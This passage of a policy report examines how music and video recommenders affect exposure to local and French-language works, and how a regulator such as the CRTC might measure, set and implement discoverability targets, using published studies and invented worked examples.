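The choice among these measures can change whether a recommender is judged good or bad. When Heitz and colleagues tested recommenders on a Danish news collection, picking articles at random produced the greatest variety of categories within each list (an intra-list distance of 0.842) but also the most fragmented readership of any method they tried.

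### What a population has in common

*Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) introduces a measure specifically for shared experience. It is based on public broadcasting, which aims to reach everyone with a varied mix of programmes. Human editors choose categories of under-represented work, and the commonality score reflects how far recommendations familiarize the whole population with those categories.

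A simplified version multiplies the users' individual chances of becoming familiar with a category. Suppose each local song in a list of ten adds 10 percentage points to that chance:

- Three local songs each for Anna and Ben: 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%
- Five for Anna and one for Ben: 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%
- Six for Anna and none for Ben: 0.6 × 0 = 0%

Impression share is 30% in all three cases, but commonality is highest when both users get some local music. If only Anna liked local music, a recommender trained to predict plays would tend to produce the last case.

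In tests with data on films, music and books, commonality did not correlate with existing measures of usefulness, diversity or fairness, and it was reasonably robust to missing labels. It therefore adds information that the other measures lack, but the tests do not establish that a higher score leads people to share more culture. The simplified formula would also be too strict for a regulator, because a single user who sees no local music brings the score to zero, and a service with millions of users will always have at least one such user.

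### Asking the public

The measures so far treat all local songs as equally worth promoting, but some public broadcasters score individual works. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) describes how the Dutch broadcaster NPO asks thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. At Swedish Radio, journalists label their own stories according to public service goals. The French pass Culture app instead calculates its novelty score with a fixed formula, without using anyone's opinion of the work.

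One way to score a list is to average the ratings, weighted by position:

V = Σ (weight of slot × rating of the work in it) / Σ weights

If people rate the local songs in Anna's list 4 out of 5 and the others 3, the list scores 3.2 with the local songs at the bottom and 3.5 with them at the top.

NPO collects ratings only from people who watched a programme, so obscure works get few or none. Meese and Herbertson propose asking a representative sample of Australians to rate news articles whether or not they would have chosen them. A model would then estimate scores for other articles from features of their headlines, including how often people search Wikipedia for the names in them. Fame is a questionable sign of public value, and using it could bring back the bias towards popular works. The survey had not yet taken place when they published the proposal, and nobody knows how well the method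 would work for songs or films. A national average could also undervalue a song in a minority language. Meese and Herbertson try to guard against this by keeping separate scores for groups with different civic priorities.

### From the harm to the measure

A regulator can narrow the choice by naming the harm it wants to prevent and then asking at what level that harm occurs. Suppose the harm is that some teenagers never come across a song in French. This happens to individual users, so an average will not show it. French songs could make up 30% of impressions even if seven users in ten saw none. The regulator should count the users who get at least a minimum amount of exposure to French songs.

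| Harm | Level | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Some teenagers never come across a song in French | Individual user | Percentage of users who get a minimum exposure |
| A service recommends local songs less than equally appealing foreign ones | Recommender system | Exposure compared with that of similar songs |
| A rule helps only a few stars | Artist or work | Gini index across local works |
| Local musicians cannot make a living | Music industry | Royalties from all services |
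| People no longer know the same local songs | Whole population | Commonality |
| People hear less French than they used to | Whole population, across all media | Hours per person, including radio |

A law that aims to prevent several of these harms needs several measures, each with its own threshold. If the regulator merged them into one score, a company could make up for the teenagers it never reached by rotating more songs for the listeners it already had.

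## Measuring the starting point: what recommenders do to local content

Before setting a target, a regulator needs to know how often a service recommends local content now, and how that compares with what its users choose for themselves. If French songs make up 5% of a service's recommendations and 5% of the plays that users start on their own, the recommendations match users' choices, but if French songs make up 10% of those plays, the service is under-recommending them.

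Canada began to debate discoverability rules with little evidence of how recommenders affect local content. Geist (2020) called the evidence of a problem "remarkably thin" in the report of a review panel that had proposed such rules to the federal government. There is more evidence now, but it is mixed.

### How a small tilt can grow

The feedback loop described in the opening section can turn a small bias against local songs into a large one. A song the recommender leaves out gets fewer plays, so the next round of training has less evidence that people like it.

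*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) isolated this feedback loop by simulating a social media feed whose 1,000 users have no tastes. To react or comment, a user picks a post at random from a feed of up to 12. When the feed ranked posts by popularity, early reactions predicted later visibility almost perfectly, even though those reactions were random. When it showed posts liked by similar users, a method called collaborative filtering, early reactions did not predict later visibility, and almost every post stayed in circulation. The collaborative filtering result may not carry over to a streaming service, where users do share tastes and many like the same hits.

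For local works, the strength of the loop depends on how much of a person's listening comes from recommendations. Suppose that 20% of the songs a listener picks unaided are local, and that this never changes. The recommender has a modest tilt: it offers local songs at only 80% of their share in the listener's history. The first recommendations are therefore 16% local. Playing them makes the history less local, so the next recommendations are less local too. If w is the part of listening that comes from recommendations, the local share eventually settles at

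20% × (1 − w) / (1 − 0.8w)

- w = 20%: 19.0%
- w = 50%: 16.7%
- w = 80%: 11.1%

Recommendations account for about 20% of plays in APEM's Spotify sample and about 80% of viewing on Netflix. The same bias against local works would reduce their share by a twentieth at the Spotify level and by more than two fifths at the Netflix level. If people played only recommendations, the local share would keep falling towards zero.

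### Which models lose local music

Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, ran the loop for 100 rounds on listening histories from Last.fm, a website where music fans log what they play. The histories covered 11,776 users and about 100,000 songs in 2018 and 2019. On average, 18% of a user's songs came from the user's own country.

In each round, a model recommended ten new songs to every user, and the simulation added one of them to the user's history. The choice was close to random, with a 15% chance for the top song and 6% for the tenth. The simulation then retrained the model on the longer histories. Lesota and colleagues tested five personalized models and one that recommended the most popular songs. The percentages below compare the local share after 100 rounds with that of the original listening.

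| Model | How it picks songs | Local share of recommendations | Local share of histories | Country mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Most-played songs the user has not heard | −47.5% | −22.5% | 0.13 |
| NeuMF | A neural network matches users with songs | −39.7% | −19.5% | 0.10 |
| MultiVAE | A neural network summarizes each history and predicts what fits it | −21.2% | −10.5% | 0.09 |
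| BPR | Learns to rank songs the user has played above others | −6.6% | −7.0% | 0.08 |
| LightGCN | Follows the links between users and songs | −3.5% (not significant) | −3.6% (not significant) | 0.08 |
| ItemKNN | Songs that share listeners with the user's past songs | +0.4% (not significant) | +2.1% (not significant) | 0.12 |

These are relative changes, so NeuMF's recommendations ended up about 11% local, compared with 18% in the original listening. NeuMF was also the least accurate of the personalized models at the start, and ItemKNN the most accurate, so the loss of local music here was not a tradeoff for better predictions.

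The last column measures how far each user's mix of local, American and other music moved from its original state. ItemKNN did worst of the personalized models on this measure, although it kept the average local share almost unchanged. Large changes in opposite directions offset each other in the average. For example, Polish listeners' local share rose by 28.5%, while British listeners' share fell by 15%.

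ItemKNN also best preserved each user's usual mix of hits, moderately popular songs and obscure ones. Lesota and colleagues do not establish why the best popularity calibration came with the worst country calibration, but the two can coexist. Replacing a moderately popular Polish song with a moderately popular Brazilian one changes the country mix but not the popularity mix. A service could therefore correct its popularity bias and still recommend less local music.

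The paper cites Finland as a country that fares badly because the data contains little of its music, but its own figures make that explanation doubtful. Finland was in the middle of the 15 countries by number of songs and slightly above the middle by plays per song. Brazil had about as many songs and fewer plays per song, yet the mix of countries in its users' listening changed less, possibly because the data included 1,064 Brazilian users and only 420 Finns. The share of Finnish music in Finns' listening also varied by model, falling by 35% under NeuMF and rising by 16% under ItemKNN, though the rise was not statistically significant.

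Under all five personalized models, the local share of Canadian users' listening fell by roughly a fifth, although not every drop was statistically significant. The American share barely changed, so music from countries other than the United States mostly replaced the Canadian songs, and a regulator tracking only the American share would have missed the decline in local music.

These figures probably overstate the effect on real listeners, because the simulated users play only what the software recommends and never search for a song or replay a favourite.

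### When the data or the labels change

*Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024), presented at the same conference in October, tested an earlier finding by Lesota's group. In 2022, that group had compared two models' recommendations with what Last.fm users played, without simulating repeated rounds. NeuMF recommended too little local music, while ItemKNN recommended more of it than people played in most countries.

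Matrosova and colleagues, some of whom work for the streaming service Deezer, repeated the comparison on the Last.fm data and on 4 million plays from Deezer. The Deezer data came from 10,000 users each in France, Germany and Brazil in March 2019. They calculated bias as the local share of a user's recommendations minus the local share of that user's listening, averaged over users.

The original result held on the original data. It did not survive a change of audience, or even a change in how the models trained. The table shows two of the combinations, each with ten recommended songs:

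| Data and training | NeuMF in Germany | ItemKNN in Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Last.fm, trained on all countries together | Too little local music | More than people played |
| Last.fm, trained on one country at a time | More than people played | Too little local music |
| Deezer, trained on all countries together | More than people played | More than people played |

Recommending more songs at a time could also reverse the direction of the effect. For NeuMF in France, it varied even between training runs that differed only by chance.

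Part of the explanation is that Last.fm attracts an unusual audience. Only one of the ten songs its French users played most was by a French artist, compared with seven on Deezer.

Missing artist origins also made the local share hard to measure. Both research groups used labels from MusicBrainz, an open encyclopedia of music, which gave a country for only 38% of Deezer plays in Brazil. Brazilian artists had 38% of those labelled plays, or 14% of all plays. The unlabelled 62% could have been by artists from any country, so the true local share was between 14% and 76%. For France, where the labels covered 76% of plays, the same calculation gives a range from 29% to 53%.

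Leaving out the unlabelled songs, as the 2022 study did, can make a loss look like a gain. Suppose most of the unlabelled Brazilian plays went to little-known Brazilian artists, and the true local share was 60%. A recommender that favours better-known, fully labelled songs might produce lists that are 45% local. The local share would have fallen by 15 points, but would appear to have risen by about 7 when compared with the labelled plays alone.

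Even with complete labels, researchers would still have to choose a definition of "local". Deezer records both the country an artist comes from and the country where the artist is active. In France, French artists had 34% of labelled plays when classified by origin and 50% when classified by activity. In Germany, NeuMF recommended too little local music if "local" meant active in Germany, and too much if it meant coming from Germany. Some results were more consistent. Brazil had the strongest bias in favour of local music in almost every setting.

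Both 2024 papers tested standard research models rather than the recommenders that streaming services actually run, so their results show what can happen, not what Spotify or Deezer does. In the 100-round simulation, NeuMF cut Italian listeners' local share by more than half, but Porcaro and Monaldi (2025), in *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*, note that local artists have remained dominant in Italy while streaming has grown. This shows that streaming does not always drive local music out, though it does not prove that recommenders helped Italian artists.

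### What Netflix's experiment says about local works

The 60-day Netflix experiment described in the opening section tested two recommenders on real subscribers, one frozen and one that Netflix kept improving. The improvements were routine: new model designs and training methods, different weights for signals such as viewing time and thumbs-up ratings, specialized ranking models for parts of the interface, and updated input data. None targeted titles by popularity. Netflix employed all six authors.

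The improvements shifted recommendations and plays from the top 5% of titles mainly to moderately popular ones, and the bottom half changed little. Aridor and colleagues also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squared shares of all titles and falls when viewing spreads out.

| Outcome | Improving system compared with the frozen one |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
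| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a simple model. When the system cannot predict what a user would like best, it recommends a hit. Better software needs less data to predict that the user would prefer something else. Moderately popular titles gain most, because they have enough plays for accurate predictions and enough potential fans for the improvement to matter. The biggest hits already reach the people who want them, and the least popular titles still have too little data.

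Because the experiment did not measure where titles came from, its implications for local works depend on how popular those works are. Netflix ranked titles' popularity by the plays of everyone in the experiment, so a series that half of Québec watches might count as only moderately popular.

Suppose improvements move 1% of all plays from the hits to the middle group. If local works have 2% of the plays among hits and 6% in the middle group, their overall share rises by 0.04 percentage points. If those figures are swapped, it falls by the same amount. Both results assume that local titles gain or lose plays in proportion to the others in their group, which nobody has tested.

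A regulator can reasonably infer from the experiment that better recommenders need not push everyone towards the same few hits, but not that Netflix treats local works neutrally, because the experiment only compared a newer system with a slightly older one. If both disfavoured local works equally, the experiment would show no difference.

### Children's videos in Kyrgyzstan

Researchers can also study a live system without the company's help, by using automated browsers that pose as users. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (*Empire Amplifier*, 2026) studied YouTube this way in Kyrgyzstan, where parents worry that the site teaches their children to prefer Russian, the language of the former Soviet rulers, over Kyrgyz. Students in the capital, Bishkek, labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand.

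New visitors to the home page in Bishkek got about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones. The mix was similar in Kochkor, a village in a region where only 0.06% of people are native Russian speakers. Search results matched the language of the query, but for terms spelled the same in both languages, such as "Minecraft", they were mostly Russian.

The researchers then gave each browser a history of ten videos and let it follow recommendations for eight steps. A browser with a history of Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mainly Kyrgyz recommendations. One with a history of Kyrgyz children's videos started the same way, but by the eighth step it was getting more English videos and more videos without words than Kyrgyz ones. Overall, it got fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new visitor who had watched nothing. A history of Russian children's videos led to more Russian videos throughout.

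A shortage of Kyrgyz children's videos does not explain this, since two channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours. Escher and colleagues did not identify the cause. One possibility is that cartoons attract viewers in many countries, so viewing data links a Kyrgyz cartoon to wordless and English ones more strongly than it links programmes for adults across languages. The effect was avoidable. When a browser had first played Kyrgyz videos for adults, as if a parent had then handed the phone to a child, Kyrgyz remained more common than Russian or English throughout.

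The title's reference to empire goes further than the evidence, which concerns one country and cannot separate the influence of Russian rule from that of ordinary viewing data. When the team tried the audit in Algeria, YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran rather than videos in French, the colonial language. The Kyrgyz results are still useful to Québec, whose government is particularly concerned about the young, because they show that a satisfactory average for all users could conceal a much worse result for children.

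### What the Canadian studies add

APEM filed three studies with the CRTC for its September 2025 hearing on music, covering promotion on streaming services, metadata, and where listening comes from. The listening study, the source of the 20% figure, used 2024 data from Spotify's dashboard for musicians on 656 artists. Jérôme Payette of APEM argued that the figure should be about 30%, and concluded that the service's tools exposed people to this music a third less than they should.

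If 30% is the right comparison, the shortfall in recommendations is larger than a third. An artist with 200 plays from recommendations and 800 from other sources gets 20% of their plays from recommendations. To reach 30% with the same 800, the artist would need about 343 plays from recommendations, so they are getting 42% fewer than that.

The 30% figure is the weak point, because Payette drew it from public statements by Spotify's founder and from studies in the United Kingdom and France, which did not cover the same artists or market. Payette also had not seen the list of artists in the sample. Loyal fans lower the percentage of plays that come from recommendations, as the previous section's example showed. Loyalty doesn't as easily explain why emerging artists, who have had less time to build a following, got an even smaller percentage of plays from recommendations than the sample as a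 whole. A fair test would compare French-language songs with other songs of similar age, genre and popularity on the same service in Québec.

Payette also cited an analysis by the company Music Tomorrow, which found that Spotify's algorithmic recommendations put francophone music at a disadvantage. Another analysis commissioned by APEM found very little Canadian or francophone music in the 25 most popular editorial playlists on Spotify and Apple Music. Spotify told the same hearing that more than a quarter of its Québec users listen to its own playlists featuring francophone music. Both sides could be right, since many people may play a francophone playlist now and then even if the service's most popular playlists contain hardly any francophone songs.

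The CRTC commissioned a broader study, *Audience at the centre* (2026), from the consulting firm Nordicity. It draws on 48 interviews and three bilingual roundtables to examine how audiences find works and what helps Canadian ones get noticed. According to Hathout's *Study suggests CRTC incentivize marketing costs for CanCon discoverability*, it recommends, among other things, letting broadcasters count some marketing and promotion towards what they must spend on Canadian content. Interviews are a good way to learn what companies do to promote a series and what gets in their way, but they cannot establish how often a recommender shows that series, or to whom.

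Market data leaves the same gap. The figure of about 8% for Canadian artists that radio consultants gave the CRTC covers only the 10,000 most-streamed songs. Music Canada, a trade association for record companies, commissioned a study of the 10,000 most-streamed artists and songs. Lists of hits omit many of the artists that discoverability rules are meant to help, and play counts alone don't show what a service recommended.

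### A baseline for each service

A regulator has to get a baseline from each service's own system rather than use a general figure, because whether a recommender favours or disfavours local content depends on the model, the market and the data. The baseline has to include separate results for the languages and age groups that the law covers.

A practical starting point is to compare the local share of what a service recommends with the local share of the plays that users start themselves, and to show how much missing labels could change the answer. For an invented music service in Québec, the figures might be:

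| | Known to be French | Origin unknown | Possible French share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended songs | 6% | 2% | 6% to 8% |
| Songs users chose themselves | 9% | 4% | 9% to 13% |

The two ranges do not overlap, so this service recommends French songs less than its users choose them, whatever the origin of the unlabeled songs. If the origin of 5% of the recommended songs were unknown, the French share of recommendations could be as high as 11%. The ranges would then overlap, and the regulator could not tell whether the service recommends French songs less than its users choose them.

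Even plays that users start themselves are an imperfect reference, because earlier recommendations helped shape users' tastes. A service whose recommendations match those plays exactly may be repeating its own past bias.

A baseline also goes out of date. At Netflix, 60 days of routine updates changed the concentration of recommendations by 5.7%. Netflix periodically tests its updates by withholding them from a small group of subscribers. If it added each title's origin to the data from those tests, it could report, without running a new experiment, how its updates affect the share of local works.

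## Setting the target and justifying it

To set a target for how much local content a service should recommend, a regulator needs an anchor, which is a figure that gives a reason for preferring one number to another. The amount the service recommends now does not provide such a reason, and the obvious anchors lead to very different targets.

### Five anchors in one market

In an invented French-speaking province with one music service, half of all plays come from recommendations and listeners start the other half themselves. French songs make up 6% of the recommended plays and 10% of the plays that listeners start, so they make up 8% of all plays. If listeners play recommended French songs as often as other recommended songs, French songs also make up 6% of what the service recommends, or three songs in a list of 50.

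| Anchor | Figure in the province | French songs in a list of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue share | 4% of songs on the service are in French | 2 |
| Present consumption | 8% of plays are of French songs | 4 |
| What users say they want | Survey respondents ask for 24% on average | 12 |
| A past level | 30% of listening was French 15 years ago | 15 |
| Share of speakers | 80% of residents speak French at home | 40 |

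The highest target is twenty times the lowest. Anchoring the target to the catalogue would let the service recommend less French music than it does now, and the target would fall further whenever suppliers uploaded more foreign songs. If the number of foreign songs doubled, the target would drop to about 2%.

Setting the target at the share of speakers treats people's language as a full description of their taste, although it sounds like the fairest choice. French speakers also enjoy songs in English and Spanish. The same reasoning works even less well for nationality. If 95% of residents were citizens, 95% of recommendations would have to be by citizens.

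The past level comes from a time when most people listened to the radio, which had its own quotas, so adopting that level means partly copying an earlier regulator's number. The survey figure is more current, but respondents give up nothing when they ask for more French songs, and a different question could produce a different average.

Some anchors also depend more on present consumption than they appear to. Music Canada found that nearly 1,000 of the 10,000 most-streamed artists in Canada were Canadian. A 10% target based on that count would mostly reflect what people already stream, because streams determined who made the list, even though it would sound like equal treatment of artists.

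### Why present consumption cannot settle it

Earlier recommendations influenced what listeners play now, so a target based on present consumption may respect their choices less than it seems to. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* argues more generally that a recommender system "co-produces the preferences" it then extracts from the data.

Jérôme Payette of APEM told the CRTC that a listener who never comes across a song can't save it, follow the artist or return to it later. He cited Spotify's figure that about half of all discoveries of new artists come through its recommendations. In APEM's sample, recommendations accounted for only 20% of plays, so their effect on future listening may be larger than that share suggests.

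The regulator could leave out recommended plays and use the 10% that listeners start themselves. But those choices also depend partly on what the service recommended before. Let r be the French share of recommendations and s the French share of the plays that listeners start, once their tastes have adjusted. In the invented province, a simple version of the relationship is

s = 10% + k × (r − 6%)

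where k is how strongly recommendations shape people's own choices. Suppose the regulator tells the service to recommend French songs exactly as often as listeners choose them. Setting r equal to s gives r = (10% − 6% × k) / (1 − k):

- k = 0: 10%
- k = 0.5: 14%
- k = 0.9: 46%

The last value of k is implausibly high, but even the first two give different targets for the same neutral-sounding instruction. If r has always been about 6%, no one can estimate k from the service's existing data. Someone would have to change the recommendations for some users and observe what they later chose for themselves.

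The calculation gives the regulator a reasonable starting point. Raising French recommendations from 6% to 10% would only match what listeners already choose, so people who want to leave the matter to listeners should have little objection. They could still argue that people use recommendations to find different kinds of music from those they search for. A target above 10% needs a justification beyond listeners' present choices.

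### The objection from audience choice

The streaming companies argue that no such justification exists. DIMA told the CRTC that listeners shape their own recommendations by what they play. It said quotas would spoil the personal experience people pay for and could send some of them back to piracy. Davies (2025), in *DIMA Remarks Before CRTC*, adds that quotas were made for radio, where everyone hears the same song, and do not fit a service with a different home page for every user.

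Official policy gives this objection some support. The federal cabinet's 2023 direction requires the CRTC to "respect audience choice" and to prefer rules that minimize the need for companies to change their algorithms. When the CRTC (2025) opened its consultation on discoverability, it said its principle was to ensure choice, "not to direct Canadians in which content they must consume".

DIMA also reports survey findings that 85% of users are satisfied with their streaming service and 80% find it easy to discover Canadian music. Spotify used the 80% figure too, according to iPhone in Canada's *Spotify Warns CRTC* (2025). DIMA cites spark*advocacy's *Streaming lets Canadians find music they love* (2024) for its figures, which describes a survey of 2,200 adults in April 2023. DIMA commissioned that survey, and Spotify is a DIMA member.

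DIMA commissioned another survey from the polling firm Leger, which questioned 1,016 Quebecers online in October 2025. According to DIMA's *New Leger Survey Shows Quebecers Value Choice and Affordability* (2025), 61% said French-language music was already easy to find on streaming services, and 66% said the government should not influence which music is available there.

Leger also surveyed Canadians for SOCAN, whose songwriters would earn more if people played more Canadian songs. In that survey, 68% agreed it was important for foreign internet and social media companies to contribute to and promote Canadian music, television and films, and 13% disagreed, as iPhone in Canada's *Streaming Companies Should Promote Canadian Music, Says SOCAN Study* reports.

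These results are compatible because the questions differ. A person can want companies to promote Canadian music and still not want the government to influence what is available. Neither question was about a target for recommendations, which would leave every song in the catalogue and change only which ones the service recommends. The SOCAN question also didn't include any downside for the listener.

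The "easy to find" figures are also weak evidence about people who are not looking for Canadian or French music, because someone who has never come across a Québec singer has no reason to complain that the singer is hard to find.

Spotify's evidence on cancellations has a similar weakness. Maxime Nivet, who works on its Canadian subscription business, told the CRTC that people who cancel never give the content as their reason. The chairperson pointed out that this supports both sides equally, since it means neither too little nor too much Canadian music is making people leave.

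### Someone always arranges the screen

Supporters of a target reply that every service already arranges the choices it offers listeners. Nordicity notes in its study for the CRTC that the way platforms are designed shapes what people find. The campaign group Friends of Canadian Media warns against letting Canadian voices be "buried by global algorithms".

Spotify's Discovery Mode shows that a service can let outside interests influence its recommendations. Artists and labels tell Spotify which songs they want it to favour, and give up part of their royalties for this (30%, according to the CRTC's chairperson). Spotify said the tool affects only a small number of playlists, and not its editorial or main personalized ones. Still, a company that adjusts some recommendations to suit record labels can't easily argue that adjusting them for a public purpose is wrong in principle.

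This reply refutes the idea that the present ranking is neutral, but it does not follow that all rankings are equally good. A ranking that tries to predict what Anna will enjoy has a better claim to serve her than one that ignores her tastes. So the regulator still has to show that its adjustment is worth making.

A second reply is that showing a song does not force anyone to play it. In the invented province, raising the target from 10% to 14% would change two songs in a list of 50, and listeners could skip both. The reply is weaker when a service starts the next song automatically, because the listener hears it before deciding. Even when listeners choose from a list, each added song displaces another they might have preferred. Experiments are needed to measure how much this reduces engagement.

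DIMA quotes a concern from Nettwerk, a large Canadian independent record label that uses streaming data to decide which artists to sign. Nettwerk said it would no longer trust Canadian artists' streaming figures, and would avoid signing those artists, if a rule changed how services presented them. The policy would then hurt the musicians it was meant to help. Services could reduce this risk by reporting plays from promoted slots separately, much as Spotify already shows artists which plays came from its recommendations.

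### Shared culture as a public good

The best justification for setting the target above what listeners choose is that shared culture is a public good. Everyone benefits if songs in French continue to thrive, including people who seldom play them, so each person has too little reason to contribute by listening.

Suppose the province has a million residents. A listener who plays a French song in place of a favourite foreign one loses one cent's worth of enjoyment. The play also helps to sustain French music, and that contribution is worth five millionths of a cent to each resident, or five cents in total. No one would make the switch for personal gain, but each switch would leave residents as a group four cents better off.

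This answers Spotify's claim that there is "no market failure" in audio streaming. Satisfied users and rising royalties show that the market serves its customers and suppliers well, but they don't show whether it undersupplies a public good.

But the argument depends on the size of the benefit. If the song were worth only half a millionth of a cent to each resident, the total would be half a cent, and the switch would leave residents worse off. The public-good argument can therefore justify a target above 10%, but it doesn't show whether the target should be 12% or 30%. The news survey that Meese and Herbertson propose would provide relevant evidence, because respondents would rate personal and public interest separately. In a similar survey about songs, a large gap between the two ratings would suggest that people value some music beyond their own enjoyment of it.

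The anthropologist Georgina Born and her colleagues, who created the commonality measure, call the value at stake cultural citizenship. Cultural citizenship depends on what a whole population has in common, which is a reason to spread French recommendations across many listeners rather than meet the target by sending them all to existing fans.

Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Right to Constructive Optimization* that people have a legitimate claim, as democratic citizens as well as consumers, to have very large platforms respect their interests when optimizing. A service that maximizes engagement could satisfy someone as a customer and still neglect their interest, as a citizen, in living in a society where French survives.

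Helberger's earlier work on exposure diversity, the variety of material that people encounter, helps to explain why such claims are hard to turn into numbers. The right mix depends on the theory of democracy behind it. A liberal theory leaves most of the choice to individuals, while under a deliberative one people should encounter views they would not have picked. Parliament can choose between such theories, but the choice cannot be derived from listening data. Meese and Herbertson also cite research in which some forms of exposure had little effect on people's attitudes and behaviour.

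Naudts and colleagues develop their right under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The act is poorly suited to cultural targets. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) lists the risks that the proposed act required very large platforms to assess, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, minors and elections. The list does not include the decline of a language, though a lawyer might argue that it falls under fundamental rights. The act also applies to companies that carry other people's content, so it probably does not cover Netflix, which selects its own catalogue.

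### Several goals in one list

A regulator usually has more than one group of works to promote. The CRTC, for example, wants services to offer works in French, English and Indigenous languages, works from official-language minorities, and works that reflect Canada's regional and cultural diversity. It does not say how much weight each group should get.

Regulators could also set a target for new artists. ADISQ told the CRTC that about three quarters of the music people stream is older material. Québec performers get 7% of on-demand streams in the province, so if the same proportion holds for them, their new songs get less than 2% of those streams. ADISQ proposed that at least 20% of the music on radio be either by emerging artists or new work by established ones, and it wanted specific expectations for streaming services too.

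Suppose the invented province sets four targets for its list of 50 songs:

- French songs: 16%, or 8 songs
- Songs in Indigenous languages: 4%, or 2 songs
- Songs by artists from outside the capital: 10%, or 5 songs
- Songs by new artists: 20%, or 10 songs

If no song counts towards more than one target, the service needs 25 songs, half the list. If songs can count towards several, it needs only ten: eight in French and two in Indigenous languages, with all ten by new artists and five by artists from outside the capital. A company would have good reason to choose the ten-song option. The few songs that satisfy several targets could then get most of the exposure, while an established French singer from the capital might get none.

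The regulator could use a points system instead, but it would then have to decide how many French songs an Indigenous song is worth. The CRTC heard a proposal to give radio stations double credit for playing Indigenous or emerging artists. Under a 35% quota, a station that played five double-credit songs in every 100 would need only 25 other Canadian songs. It would play 30 Canadian songs instead of 35, and other Canadian artists would get less airplay.

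However, local works do not always have to compete with one another. Schick, a manager who appeared at the same hearing, described releasing two songs in Cree by a First Nations artist to 48 radio stations in Québec, all of which played them. This is one artist's experience on radio, but it suggests that a French-language audience can be a market for Indigenous music, even if French-language and Indigenous works also compete for the same slots.

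If the rule doesn't set the weights, the company will. Under the CRTC's framework, each service will propose its own commitments, so a product team could decide how much exposure Cree songs get compared with French ones. An elected legislature has the best claim to choose the goals and their order of priority. The regulator can then turn them into numbers after a public hearing, while the company decides which songs to recommend.

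Small groups need separate minimums, because a majority vote or a national survey could easily give them a weight close to zero. They should also have a say in who qualifies. Schick asked for a national consensus on who counts as an Indigenous artist, with proof of identity, because false claims of Indigenous identity are a growing problem in the music industry.

### Filters and opt-outs

A user control, such as the filter for French works that the CRTC suggests, might seem to avoid the argument over the target, because nobody would get more French music without asking for it and the regulator would not need to choose a number.

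The success of an optional setting would depend on how many people used it. Spotify told the CRTC that more than half of its listeners in Québec play francophone playlists made by other users, which is some indirect evidence of voluntary interest. But the figure doesn't show how often they listen. Choosing a playlist is also easier than finding a setting, and it's a smaller commitment because a setting changes what someone hears every day.

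Suppose 10% of listeners in the invented province turn on a filter that makes half of their recommendations French, while everyone else's recommendations stay 6% French. The average rises to 10.4%, but nine listeners in ten notice no difference, and those who turned on the filter were probably already fans of French music. Now suppose the service raises everyone to 14% and lets people opt out. If 10% go back to the old mix, the average is 13.2%, and nine listeners in ten hear more French songs than before. The same number of people used the control in both cases, so the difference comes from the default.

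European law already requires one kind of opt-out. Very large platforms must offer a version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025). Meese and Herbertson criticize this as a binary choice between personalized recommendations and none. The opt-out might not help local music either, since the simplest replacement for personalized recommendations is a list of popular songs. ADISQ told the CRTC that in one week of September 2025, only two of the 100 most-played songs in Québec were by Québec artists, at numbers 81 and 90.

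Letting listeners opt out of the cultural target would be more useful. It would largely answer the objection that the target overrides audience choice, and the opt-out rate would help the regulator assess the target. If 3% of listeners opted out at a target of 14% and 30% did at a target of 25%, the regulator would have evidence of how listeners respond to the target, which the old consumption data could not provide. But a company that dislikes the target could advertise the opt-out on every screen, and one that wants to look successful could hide it in a menu, so the regulator would also have to specify where it appears.

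## Building the target into the ranking

Once a service has a target for local works, its engineers have to change the software to meet it. They can add a row to the page, retrain the model that predicts what people will play, or do something in between. These methods differ in how closely they hit the target, how much they reduce predicted relevance and which users see the local works.

An invented page with five slots makes the differences easy to calculate. The software has scored three foreign works and two local ones for a user called Anna, and puts the highest score first:

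| Slot | Position weight | Work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Foreign A | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.63 | Foreign B | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Local A | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.43 | Foreign C | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.39 | Local B | 0.30 |

The page uses the same logarithmic weights as before, which add up to 2.95. Local works hold 0.89 of that, or 30% of the exposure. The page's predicted relevance, the sum of each score multiplied by its weight, is 1.429. The regulator wants local works to have at least 40% of the exposure.

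### A row of their own

The smallest change is to add a dedicated row or playlist. The software selects the local works, sorts them by score and puts them in a fixed place on the page. This requires a label showing whether each work is local, and enough local works to fill the row. The rest of the page stays the same.

An algorithm that works well on a large catalogue can do badly when it ranks only local works. In *Evaluating Recommender System Algorithms for Generating Local Music Playlists*, Akimchuk, Clerico and Turnbull (2019) took playlists containing songs by local artists for each of eight American cities. They hid those songs and had several algorithms rank all of the city's songs by how well they fitted the rest of the playlist. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a simple method that looks for songs appearing in the same playlists scored 0.32, sorting by popularity scored 0.21 and shuffling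 the songs scored 0.17. Two versions of matrix factorization, which usually does best on large catalogues, scored only 0.06 and 0.03, though one of them did about as well as the simple method at picking artists instead of songs. A company that reuses its main model for a row of local works should therefore check that it ranks them better than a random shuffle does.

The row's place on the page limits how much exposure it can get. If a page has ten rows and the same logarithmic weights apply to them, a local row gets 22% of the exposure when it is first, 14% when it is second and 8% when it is sixth. Even the top position falls far short of 40%. The row would also be one of the "silos" that the CRTC warns against, unless local works appeared in the other rows too.

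Little research helps engineers decide where such a row should go. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes building a personalized news service and finding few usable results on how to combine sections chosen by editors with sections chosen by software. Evaluating a page with sections was also difficult because the standard offline tests assume a single list.

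### A fixed bonus

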